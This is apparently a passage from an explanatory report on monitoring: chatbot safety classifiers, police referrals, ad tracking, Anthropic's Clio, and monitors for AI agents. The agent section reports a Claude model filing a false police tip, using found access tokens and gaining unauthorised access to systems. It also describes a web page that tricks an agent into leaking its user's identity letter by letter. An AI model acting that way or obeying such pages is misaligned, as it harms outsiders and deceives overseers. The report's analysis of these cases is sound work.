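The temporary permission has lasted beyond its planned end in August 2024, and the Council now wants to make it permanent. The range of content it covers has grown much less. The 2021 rule already covered all three detection tasks and excluded audio. Compulsory scanning has repeatedly failed to become law, and a July 2025 draft had already narrowed it to images and web links, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*.

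European law has not extended message scanning to other crimes, but officials have shown interest. At a 2022 meeting with the Commission, Europol suggested that other areas of crime would benefit from detection, according to minutes that Balkan Insight reported in 2023. Hash matching had already spread beyond child abuse material within seven years of PhotoDNA. In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. They used it mainly for material that people had posted, which was much less intrusive than searching private messages.

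Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 allows the regulator, Ofcom, to require online services to use technology that detects child abuse material in public or private communications, and terrorist material in public ones. The government said it would not use the power on encrypted messages until this was technically feasible.

The record so far supports the critics' claim that there is constant pressure to widen scanning, but gives less support to the claim that nobody can resist it. The protection for encrypted messages became stronger in July 2026, though France immediately objected to its "very broad" wording in a statement included in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). Less than five months later, Ireland proposed removing the equivalent protection from the permanent law. A company can change its own software alone, but Ireland needs the consent of the Parliament that voted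 for the protection in July.

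## Safety classifiers on chatbot conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, run classifiers over their users' conversations to look for planned violence, child abuse and other misuse. Staff may read what the classifiers flag, and OpenAI reports some cases to the police.

Unlike a phone carrying a call, a chatbot has to process what the user says to respond, so the text is on the company's servers in readable form before any safety check begins. The company doesn't need to copy it from the user's browser, which is how Urban VPN collected conversations. Scanning therefore gives the company no new text, but a flag labels the user and can lead the company to keep the conversation for longer, show it to staff or pass it to the police.

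### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the process:

1. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, blocklists, hash matching and reasoning models, which work through a problem before giving an answer.
2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's past behaviour.
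3. The staff dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or ban the user. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.
4. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, a more in-depth investigation assesses the risk using structured criteria.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

When users seem likely to harm themselves, ChatGPT directs them to crisis services, and OpenAI may alert the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs.

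The human reviewers are there partly because violence is rare. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Suppose 900 of them, or one in a million, are planning serious violence in a given quarter. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 901,000 people, of whom 810 would be planning violence. Spending ten minutes reading each flagged person's conversations would occupy about 300 full-time reviewers for the quarter.

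OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). That is roughly one for every 4.5 million users. OpenAI did not say how many people its systems flagged, which countries the referrals went to or how many led to an arrest, so outsiders can't calculate the precision of its classifiers or reviewers.

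Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI about how long it keeps flagged conversations, while OpenAI publishes more about when it calls the police. The dates in the table show when each policy or description was current.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the systems scan | Users' content and behaviour (April 2026) | Chats and coding sessions (July 2026) |
| Ordinary chats | Erased within 30 days of the user deleting them, with exceptions (2025) | The same; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training (July 2026) |
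| Flagged chats | No period given in its account of enforcement (April 2026) | Up to 2 years for the text and 7 years for classifier scores (July 2026) |
| Who reviews flagged chats | Trained staff with limited access (April 2026) | Authorised trust and safety staff (2025) |
| When police learn of a case | When the risk to others is imminent and credible (April 2026) | No test in its retention rules (July 2026) |
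| Business customers | Misuse logs for up to 30 days by default when firms connect their own software (2025) | The same periods for flagged chats as for consumers (November 2025) |
| Zero-retention contracts | Content stays out of misuse logs for approved customers (2025) | Classifier results may remain (2025); a reported 30-day minimum for some models (June 2026) |

The seven-year period comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* If a classifier flags a novelist's questions about poison in December 2026, Anthropic may keep the conversation until December 2028 and the score until December 2033. During the last five of those years, nobody could reread the conversation to check whether the score was a mistake. A long record helps Anthropic recognise someone who returns with the same harmful request, but a score without the text is weak evidence that the request is the same.

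Business customers can negotiate some of these terms. For example, Anthropic anonymises an organisation's data for research only if the contract permits it. A zero-retention contract offers the most protection, but it may not cover every model. According to the title of a June 2026 thread on the forum Hacker News, Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models.

Courts and police can also ask for whatever a company has kept. In May 2025, a federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI had to keep storing new ones until September. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of user accounts and disclosed data in 62 cases. In the first half of 2026 it received 146 such requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, while requests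 for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. These requests are separate from OpenAI's own referrals to the authorities.

Reports of child abuse material are much more common than referrals over violence. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house, in the first half of 2026. The quarterly average, about 63,000, was some 300 times the number of violence referrals it made in the third quarter. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced another detection tool and new ways to interrupt harmful behaviour.

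### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured about 25 others, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

The suspected Canadian shooter's account described gun violence, and OpenAI's staff debated whether to contact Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered both banning it and referring it to police. They banned it but did not refer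 it, because they found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required at the time for a referral.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts, but it found her second account only after her name became public. OpenAI then gave that account to the police. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not contacted the police until after the shooting.

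OpenAI had already loosened its test for referrals in the months before the letter. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

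OpenAI also made the wording of its policy firmer. In 2025, it wrote that it "may refer" a case of imminent danger to the police (quoted in heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*). By April 2026, it wrote that "we notify law enforcement". But The Next Web (2026) points out that the changes are voluntary, OpenAI can reverse them at any time, and no Canadian law requires AI companies to report threats.

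It is hard to know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Canadian police would have received it eight months in advance, and it would have contained no plan for them to investigate. But they said afterwards that they had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. An officer who knew this could have taken a report about violent chats much more seriously than OpenAI's reviewer, who did not know it.

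The broader policy depends on how many other accounts look like this one. Nobody has published the true ratio, but suppose that one in 5,000 users who write about violence in a similar way, without describing a plan, goes on to attack someone. Referring all of them to the police would mean reporting 4,999 harmless people for every attacker. That might be justified to prevent a massacre if the police only checked their own records first, but probably not if armed officers went to each door.

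Rijo describes one of the cases OpenAI cites in support of its referrals, the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities allege that he spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, and the conditions of his release include an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

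If the accusation is right, the referral may have saved a child. The man's lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The same sentence might be part of a plan or an answer to a question in a piece of fiction, and a court would need both sides of the conversation to tell which.

### Lawsuits over too little protection

Families of victims of the British Columbia shooting have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when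 it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI disputes the families' allegations and told Tech Policy Press that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

A company facing such claims has a strong reason to monitor more. If it misses a dangerous user, the victims may sue, but if a reviewer reads a harmless chat, the user will usually never find out. But the states' complaints also concern what ChatGPT told people, and OpenAI could fix some of that by changing the model's answers, without reading more conversations.

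Two weeks after the states sued, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, which requires no extra monitoring. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on hurting someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates their child's account over violence.

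To decide who gets the teenage version, OpenAI estimates the age of every user, including adults, from signals such as behaviour, and keeps checking as new signals arrive. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct this by verifying their age with an outside company, Persona. If the system wrongly placed 1% of 800 million adults in the teenage version, eight million people would have to accept restrictions meant for teenagers or give another company evidence of their age.

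The extra monitoring doesn't always produce the promised protection. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports on tests with more than 4,000 prompts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents' accounts, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI says it sends these alerts only in rare cases of acute distress, so a high threshold may explain some of the missing alerts. But a parent relying on them would not have learned about these conversations, even though OpenAI's systems were processing everything the teenager wrote.

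### Lawsuits over too many readers

The opposite complaint reached the courts in September 2026. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies. OpenAI uses this feedback to improve the model, for example by making it flatter users less. The contractors may see whole conversations, though not usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) also reports. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

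Project Lily is a quality programme, and nothing in these reports suggests that its contractors handle safety cases. The distinction matters because users can opt out of having their chats used for training, but not out of safety checks. It may make little difference to someone whose marriage a stranger is reading about. One person who works with the prompts told Cox they didn't think users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

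Two users responded with a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because outside companies' staff review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In Europe, the company that collects the data must tell people about this kind of sharing, under a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court cited in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). So OpenAI could not leave that duty to the firms that employ the contractors.

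The FTC is examining both safety and privacy complaints. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A company that keeps more conversations to satisfy the agency on safety could then have to defend that decision against a privacy complaint.

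### Do people hold back when they expect to be watched?

Monitoring does harm if people avoid asking a chatbot about suicide, abuse or a frightening symptom because they think somebody may read the question. Lawyers call this avoidance a chilling effect, and referral counts don't measure it.

The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), compared views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the news. Views fell by 20% to 30%, even though reading the articles was legal. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period and found a smaller fall, of a few percent, in searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

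An experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, *It's Only a Computer* (2014), is closer to a chatbot user's situation. They had 239 people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things and showed sadness more openly than those who believed a person was controlling it. This suggests that people confide in ChatGPT partly because they think no human is there.

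None of these studies tested ChatGPT. News of a government programme may frighten people more than a line in a company's policy, and readers may have lost interest in terrorism in 2013 for other reasons, though Penney checked for this by comparing the terrorism articles with others. Many ChatGPT users also seem unaware of human review, which can't deter people who don't know about it. OpenAI could measure the effect by showing a clear notice about review to a random group of users, then comparing how often they and other users asked about sensitive subjects.

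If even 1% of ChatGPT's users decided against asking one sensitive question a year, nine million questions would go unasked. Some of those questions would come from people with harmful intentions, whom OpenAI would be glad to deter. But someone planning an attack can use another chatbot, including one that runs on their own computer, and a frightened teenager may not ask anyone else.

### Advertising at OpenAI

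OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. PPC Land reports that the initial price was $60 per thousand views and that each advertiser had to commit at least $200,000. According to The Keyword, OpenAI updated its American privacy policy on 30 April to disclose its advertising practices, and turned marketing cookies on by default for free users. Under the version that took effect on 10 September, users of the free and Go plans receive personalised advertisements, and OpenAI shares data with selected marketing partners, according to a summary by the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

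The Keyword cites an Adweek report that OpenAI hopes to earn about $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. OpenAI has not confirmed either figure. OpenAI has 900 million users, so the first target is about $2.80 per user per year, similar to the one-off value that Ascential's investment implied for each of Avast's users. The second target is 40 times as large, so even if the number of users doubled, OpenAI would have to earn 20 times as much from each one. It could do this by showing more advertisements or by charging more for each, and advertisers usually pay more when they know more about the person they reach.

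Advertising creates the kind of pressure that causes incentive drift. A conversation about debt is useful to a reviewer looking for someone in distress and to a lender looking for customers. OpenAI had much less reason to care about the lender's use when it had no advertising business. According to PPC Land, the signals OpenAI says it uses to choose advertisements include the topic of the current conversation, past chats, ChatGPT's memory of the user and the user's responses to earlier advertisements.

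In September 2026, the researcher behind Buchodi's Threat Intel described a cookie named __obi that OpenAI uses for advertising. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) explains how it works. When someone opens ChatGPT, their browser generates a random identifier, and OpenAI's server returns a signed token linking the identifier to the person's account. The browser then sends the token to OpenAI's advertising service, which stores the identifier in a cookie that lasts a year.

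Suppose the same person then visits a shop that advertises on ChatGPT and has installed OpenAI's measurement code. The browser sends the cookie with its request for the code, before any of the code runs. OpenAI can also receive details of the page, such as which product the person is looking at. The code also collects email addresses and phone numbers, often from forms or the shop's other tracking tools. In the researcher's data, 685 events contained information gathered this way and 255 contained information the shop had deliberately supplied.

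The researcher concluded that the design appears to let OpenAI connect visits to advertisers' sites with ChatGPT accounts, but did not observe that connection, which would happen on OpenAI's servers. Ofonagoro (2026) also reported the discovery in *ChatGPT Cookie Can Follow Users to Third-Party Sites, Researcher Finds*. OpenAI's developer documentation confirms that the code measures activity on websites and can match it automatically to improve the measurement. When OpenAI announced advertising in January, it promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell users' data to them. That promise predates the cookie report and doesn't address it, because the cookie carries information from advertisers' sites to OpenAI.

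None of this is evidence that OpenAI uses safety data for advertising. The cookie reports concern shopping and browsing. The disclosed advertising signals don't include safety flags, classifier scores or reviewers' notes, and no source here describes such data reaching an advertiser or OpenAI's advertising system. But the safety and advertising systems both work on the same conversations, so whether they stay separate depends on OpenAI's internal rules.

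Outsiders would find it hard to test that separation. A researcher could create pairs of accounts, discuss violence on one account in each pair and compare the advertisements. But if the advertisements differed, the cause might be either a safety flag or the topic of the conversation itself. An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could test the separation more directly by checking which programs can read the scores.

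### Clio, a way to study conversations in groups

Companies can learn some of what they need for safety without anyone reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024), looks for patterns across large numbers of conversations:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and writes a short summary, leaving out names and other private details. A nurse in Leeds who asks how to fight a parking fine becomes "a request for help contesting a parking fine".
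2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then forms clusters. It picks a set of central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its cluster and repeats this until the clusters settle.
3. Clio discards clusters that come from too few separate accounts or conversations. Claude gives each remaining cluster a title and a description, again without private details, and arranges them under broader headings.
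4. A final check by Claude audits the descriptions and removes any that might identify someone. Analysts then see the clusters that remain.

Each step guards against mistakes in the one before it. For example, if the first summary wrongly includes the name of the nurse's employer, the description of a cluster of several hundred parking disputes is unlikely to repeat it.

Researchers used Clio to sort a million Claude conversations by topic. More than 10% were about developing web and mobile applications, over 7% were about education, and almost 6% were about business strategy. To check Clio's accuracy, the researchers ran it on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

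Clio has also helped with safety. It found a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation looked alarming. It also showed that Anthropic's other classifiers had missed some harmful requests involving translation and had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their own CVs or with the game Dungeons & Dragons. Correcting such mistakes could directly protect privacy. If CVs accounted for 5% of all flags, fixing that mistake would spare 5% of the flagged users from having a reviewer read their conversation.

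A Claude model still reads every conversation in the sample, and there is no mathematical guarantee that the four steps remove every private detail. *Cliopatra* (2026) describes an attack on the minimum group size. Suppose Clio requires each group to include at least 20 accounts, and an attacker knows a little about a patient who uses the chatbot. The attacker could open 19 accounts and write chats similar to the patient's, so that Clio groups them with the patient's chats. The group's description would then contain details about only one real person. In tests on invented medical chats, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom could recover the medical history in 39% of cases. The attacker would also need to see Clio's output, which only Anthropic staff can normally see, apart from the results Anthropic publishes.

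Anthropic has continued to use Clio, including for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. Google researchers proposed a more rigorous alternative, Urania, in 2025. It builds its summaries from keywords that it selects under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person can affect the result. In its simplest form, the limit is

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without them)

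Here ε (epsilon) is a number the designer chooses, and a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding one person's conversations can make any given result at most about 11% more likely. The system achieves this by adding random noise. If 5,000 people ask about parking fines, a random error of ten or so hides whether the nurse is among them but barely changes the total. The noise distorts small clusters more, so Urania loses some detail that Clio would keep.

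The same limit means a method like this can't be used to stop one dangerous person. Suppose its output triggered an alarm that went off by mistake 1% of the time. With ε at 0.1, adding the conversations of somebody planning a murder could raise the chance of an alarm to at most about 1.1%. Making the alarm sensitive to that one person would require a much larger ε, which would remove the privacy.

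Clio has the same problem in a less mathematical form. A person with a unique plan forms a cluster of one, which Clio removes because it is below the minimum group size. If the person falls into a larger cluster, such as 5,000 people asking about past shootings, the analyst learns that the cluster exists but not which member to worry about. Anthropic deals with this by letting a small number of authorised staff link the results of safety-focused Clio runs to individual accounts. This makes the runs more useful for catching offenders but removes the protection the grouping was meant to provide.

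Like Google's call filter, a chatbot can also respond to the user without alerting anyone else. It can refuse to help, suggest a crisis line or end the conversation. This is probably the best response for most people who are only a danger to themselves or are writing in anger, but it doesn't warn a potential victim, and a user who has decided to attack someone can leave the conversation.

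## Monitors that watch AI agents

A chatbot receives what its user types, but an AI agent can also open the user's inbox, edit files, run code and pay for things. To check this work, a monitor has to read some of what the agent reads, which may include messages from people who don't know the agent exists.

An agent with more access can do more harm if it makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's introduction to monitoring, *Technical primer* (2026). The agents that most need a monitor are therefore often those that handle the most private information.

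### An agent books a trip

Suppose Priya, who works for an engineering firm, asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon for herself and her colleague Tom. The agent searches her work inbox for the dates. It opens an email in which Tom says he can't fly on Tuesday because he has chemotherapy, and another in which a client mentions a lawsuit that isn't public. It then compares flights, enters both travellers' passport details and pays with a company card.

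*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. A table in the paper also separates the bare actions from their inputs, the text the agent reads or enters.

| What the monitor reads | What it sees of the trip | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | The agent searched the inbox, opened six messages, visited three travel sites and paid €640 | A payment over the limit, or a visit to a forbidden site |
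| Actions and inputs | The same, plus the emails, the passport numbers and the text of the travel sites | Hidden instructions on a website, or private data going to the wrong recipient |
| Actions, inputs and reasoning | The same, plus the agent's notes, such as "Tom is having treatment, so avoid early flights" | A plan to get around a restriction, sometimes before the agent acts on it |

Priya's use of the agent imposes a privacy externality on Tom and the client, who never agreed to any of this. The agent's written reasoning can also contain information that isn't in any email. If Priya's calendar shows three visits to a fertility clinic, the agent might note that she is probably trying to have a baby and keep the time of her next appointment clear.

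A monitor that read only actions would best protect Tom's privacy, but it could miss some attacks. Willison (2026) describes a web page that tricked Claude by claiming that AI assistants had to prove who they were working for. It told Claude to find its user's profile by moving through the site one letter at a time. Each page Claude opened gave the site's owner another letter, until the owner had the user's name, home city and employer. The trick is obvious from the instructions on the page, but in a list of actions it would look like someone browsing a website.

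Other methods can't yet fully replace reading an agent's visible reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its instructions banned creating accounts, entering personal data and buying anything, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

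Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent 81 days treating it as a real lead.

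The model had left the name and contact fields empty, so the police had little reason to connect the tip with Anthropic. Without Anthropic's records, probably nobody would have found out that an AI system wrote it. The records also helped Anthropic judge why the model wrote the tip. The company thinks the model was producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change that view.

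The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, Claude found working access tokens, which act as passwords for software, in the settings of a local government's property map. It used them to query the map's server. A monitor with access only to the request to a government server might have classified it as ordinary research. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

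Finding such an action in a log doesn't undo it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. After earlier incidents in July, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the tip, because that model was meant to have internet access. Anthropic has since built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases it disclosed in October, but this is weak evidence of how well they would handle a new kind of mistake.

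Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring is reliable. This protects outsiders without requiring more monitoring. Priya's employer could similarly limit her agent to approved travel sites and cap its spending at €1,000. These limits would reduce the damage from a mistake, but the agent would still need to read her inbox to find the dates, and it could give an approved site more information than the booking requires.

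### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how much a company may have to search to find a few serious cases. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting records for an outside evaluator, Anthropic found relevant transcripts that the scan had missed and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

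It then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, a rate of one incident per 2.3 million transcripts reviewed.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, cites figures from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos Preview in which serious misconduct is also rare. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, and transferring data without permission in fewer than two per million. Almost everything a monitor reads is therefore harmless, which matters more for privacy when the transcripts come from people's inboxes than when they come from artificial tests.

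Monitors could read less by adopting the two-stage search. Only 1.9% of the transcripts went on to the second stage, and the rest underwent only a narrow search. A monitor at Priya's firm could likewise start with actions and open the emails only if it noticed something suspicious, such as a payment to an unfamiliar company. Tom's email would then usually stay unread. But this design would miss any attack that looked harmless in the first stage, as the letter-by-letter trick might.

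### What the logs hold and who can search them

Companies that use agents can buy monitoring software or use the agent's built-in logging. The products below had these default settings in 2025.

| Product | What it records | How long | Who can search it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Purview, for the assistant Copilot | Who used Copilot, when, and which files it opened; the text is stored separately | 180 days for standard audit records | Administrators with audit rights; investigators can search the text |
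| LangSmith, for software developers | Each step of an agent's work, including inputs and outputs | 14 days, or 400 for extended records | Members of the customer's workspace with access |
| Tracing in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents | Model outputs and tool use, including potentially sensitive content | Set by OpenAI's service | Developers with access to the customer's account |
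| Usage reporting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, if the customer turns it on | Activity such as code changes and active time; the text of prompts is left out | As long as the customer chooses | Whoever runs the customer's logging system |

A company can change many of these settings. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers leave out sensitive content, while Claude Code lets them include prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic also let large business customers export staff conversations to other software for legal searches or security checks. The employer then decides how long to keep the copies.

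A log that includes inputs contains a second copy of Tom's email, with its own deletion date. If Tom regrets mentioning his illness and asks Priya to delete the email, the copy in the log may remain for another year. Priya may not know the copy exists, and the security analyst who can search it may never have met Tom.

### Zero retention and the need to look back

A zero-retention contract stops an AI provider from storing the content of a customer's requests after answering them. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want this, but it also stops the provider from searching past requests for misuse that nobody recognised at the time.

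The reported 30-day minimum retention period for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models is a compromise, and Anthropic's own incidents suggest it might be too short to catch some problems. The company found the false tip after 72 days and the January incident after about seven months. The transcripts came from its own tests, so customers' contracts didn't apply, but it could not have found either case this way if it had deleted them after 30 days.

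As of 2025, OpenAI did not offer tracing in its Agents SDK to customers with a zero-retention agreement. Those customers could keep their own logs instead, so a zero-retention agreement with the provider can lead an employer to retain more data itself. Keeping the logs in-house would protect their contents from OpenAI but make them more accessible to the managers of the people whose work they describe.

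A provider can avoid some of the conflict by checking each conversation before the text disappears. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

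On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so 78% isn't the share of all harmful conversations that the method catches. Since June, the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

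If a provider kept only the assessment and deleted the conversation, it could not correct false flags. The classifier scores that Anthropic keeps after deleting the text have the same weakness. At a 1% false-positive rate, a customer with 100,000 harmless conversations a month would have about 1,000 of these flags. The explanation in an assessment might also repeat a private detail. If an attacker split a crime into harmless-looking requests from many accounts, the separate assessments might not contain enough information to connect the requests.

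### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders can't properly judge a company's monitoring without seeing its records. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

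Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Both that article and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) report that Anthropic can require the employees to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports. For METR's separate investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. That investigation was to last eight weeks, with a possible extension.

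METR had worked under tighter limits before. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto the review but did not, and it made no redactions. Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples, missing from the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

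Greater access also gave Anthropic more to redact. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but a report on monitoring could have similar redactions.

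Anthropic described those redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They were meant to protect the company's secrets, not the people who appear in agent logs. An evaluator who opens a customer's logs is another stranger who could read about Tom's chemotherapy. Companies could remove personal details before evaluators see the logs, or let evaluators examine the monitoring system using invented inboxes.

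### From watching agents to watching workers

A log of an agent's work is also a record of the person who gave the instructions. A manager searching Priya's log could see that she was working at 22:40, that the agent writes most of her reports, and that it opened a job offer from a rival firm while looking for a flight confirmation. In August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring, which reviews work afterwards, to most of its internal agent use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers this kind of review and systems that block actions.

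Employers already use AI to monitor some workers directly. Co-op Legal Services, which advises people in Britain on wills and probate, uses an OpenAI-powered system to record customer calls and score them against more than 50 criteria. Managers receive pass-or-fail scores for dozens of staff, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Co-op introduced the system to assess calls, so it offers a comparison with agent monitoring rather than an example of security logs being repurposed.

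Caoilionn Hurley, managing director of Co-op Life Services, said reviewing every conversation helps the company maintain high standards and coach its staff, and that human judgement remains central. But the data also help identify ways to increase sales. One employee said the system was different from "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes" and called it oppressive and dystopian. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union warned that automated monitoring could make people's work more intense and employers too reliant on unaccountable systems.

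If a manager listens to five of an adviser's 300 monthly calls, the manager hears fewer than 2% of them. One impatient reply would probably go unnoticed, but it could lower the adviser's score when every call is monitored. But a complete record can be fairer to a good adviser than five calls chosen by a hostile manager, provided the adviser can see the scores and challenge mistakes.

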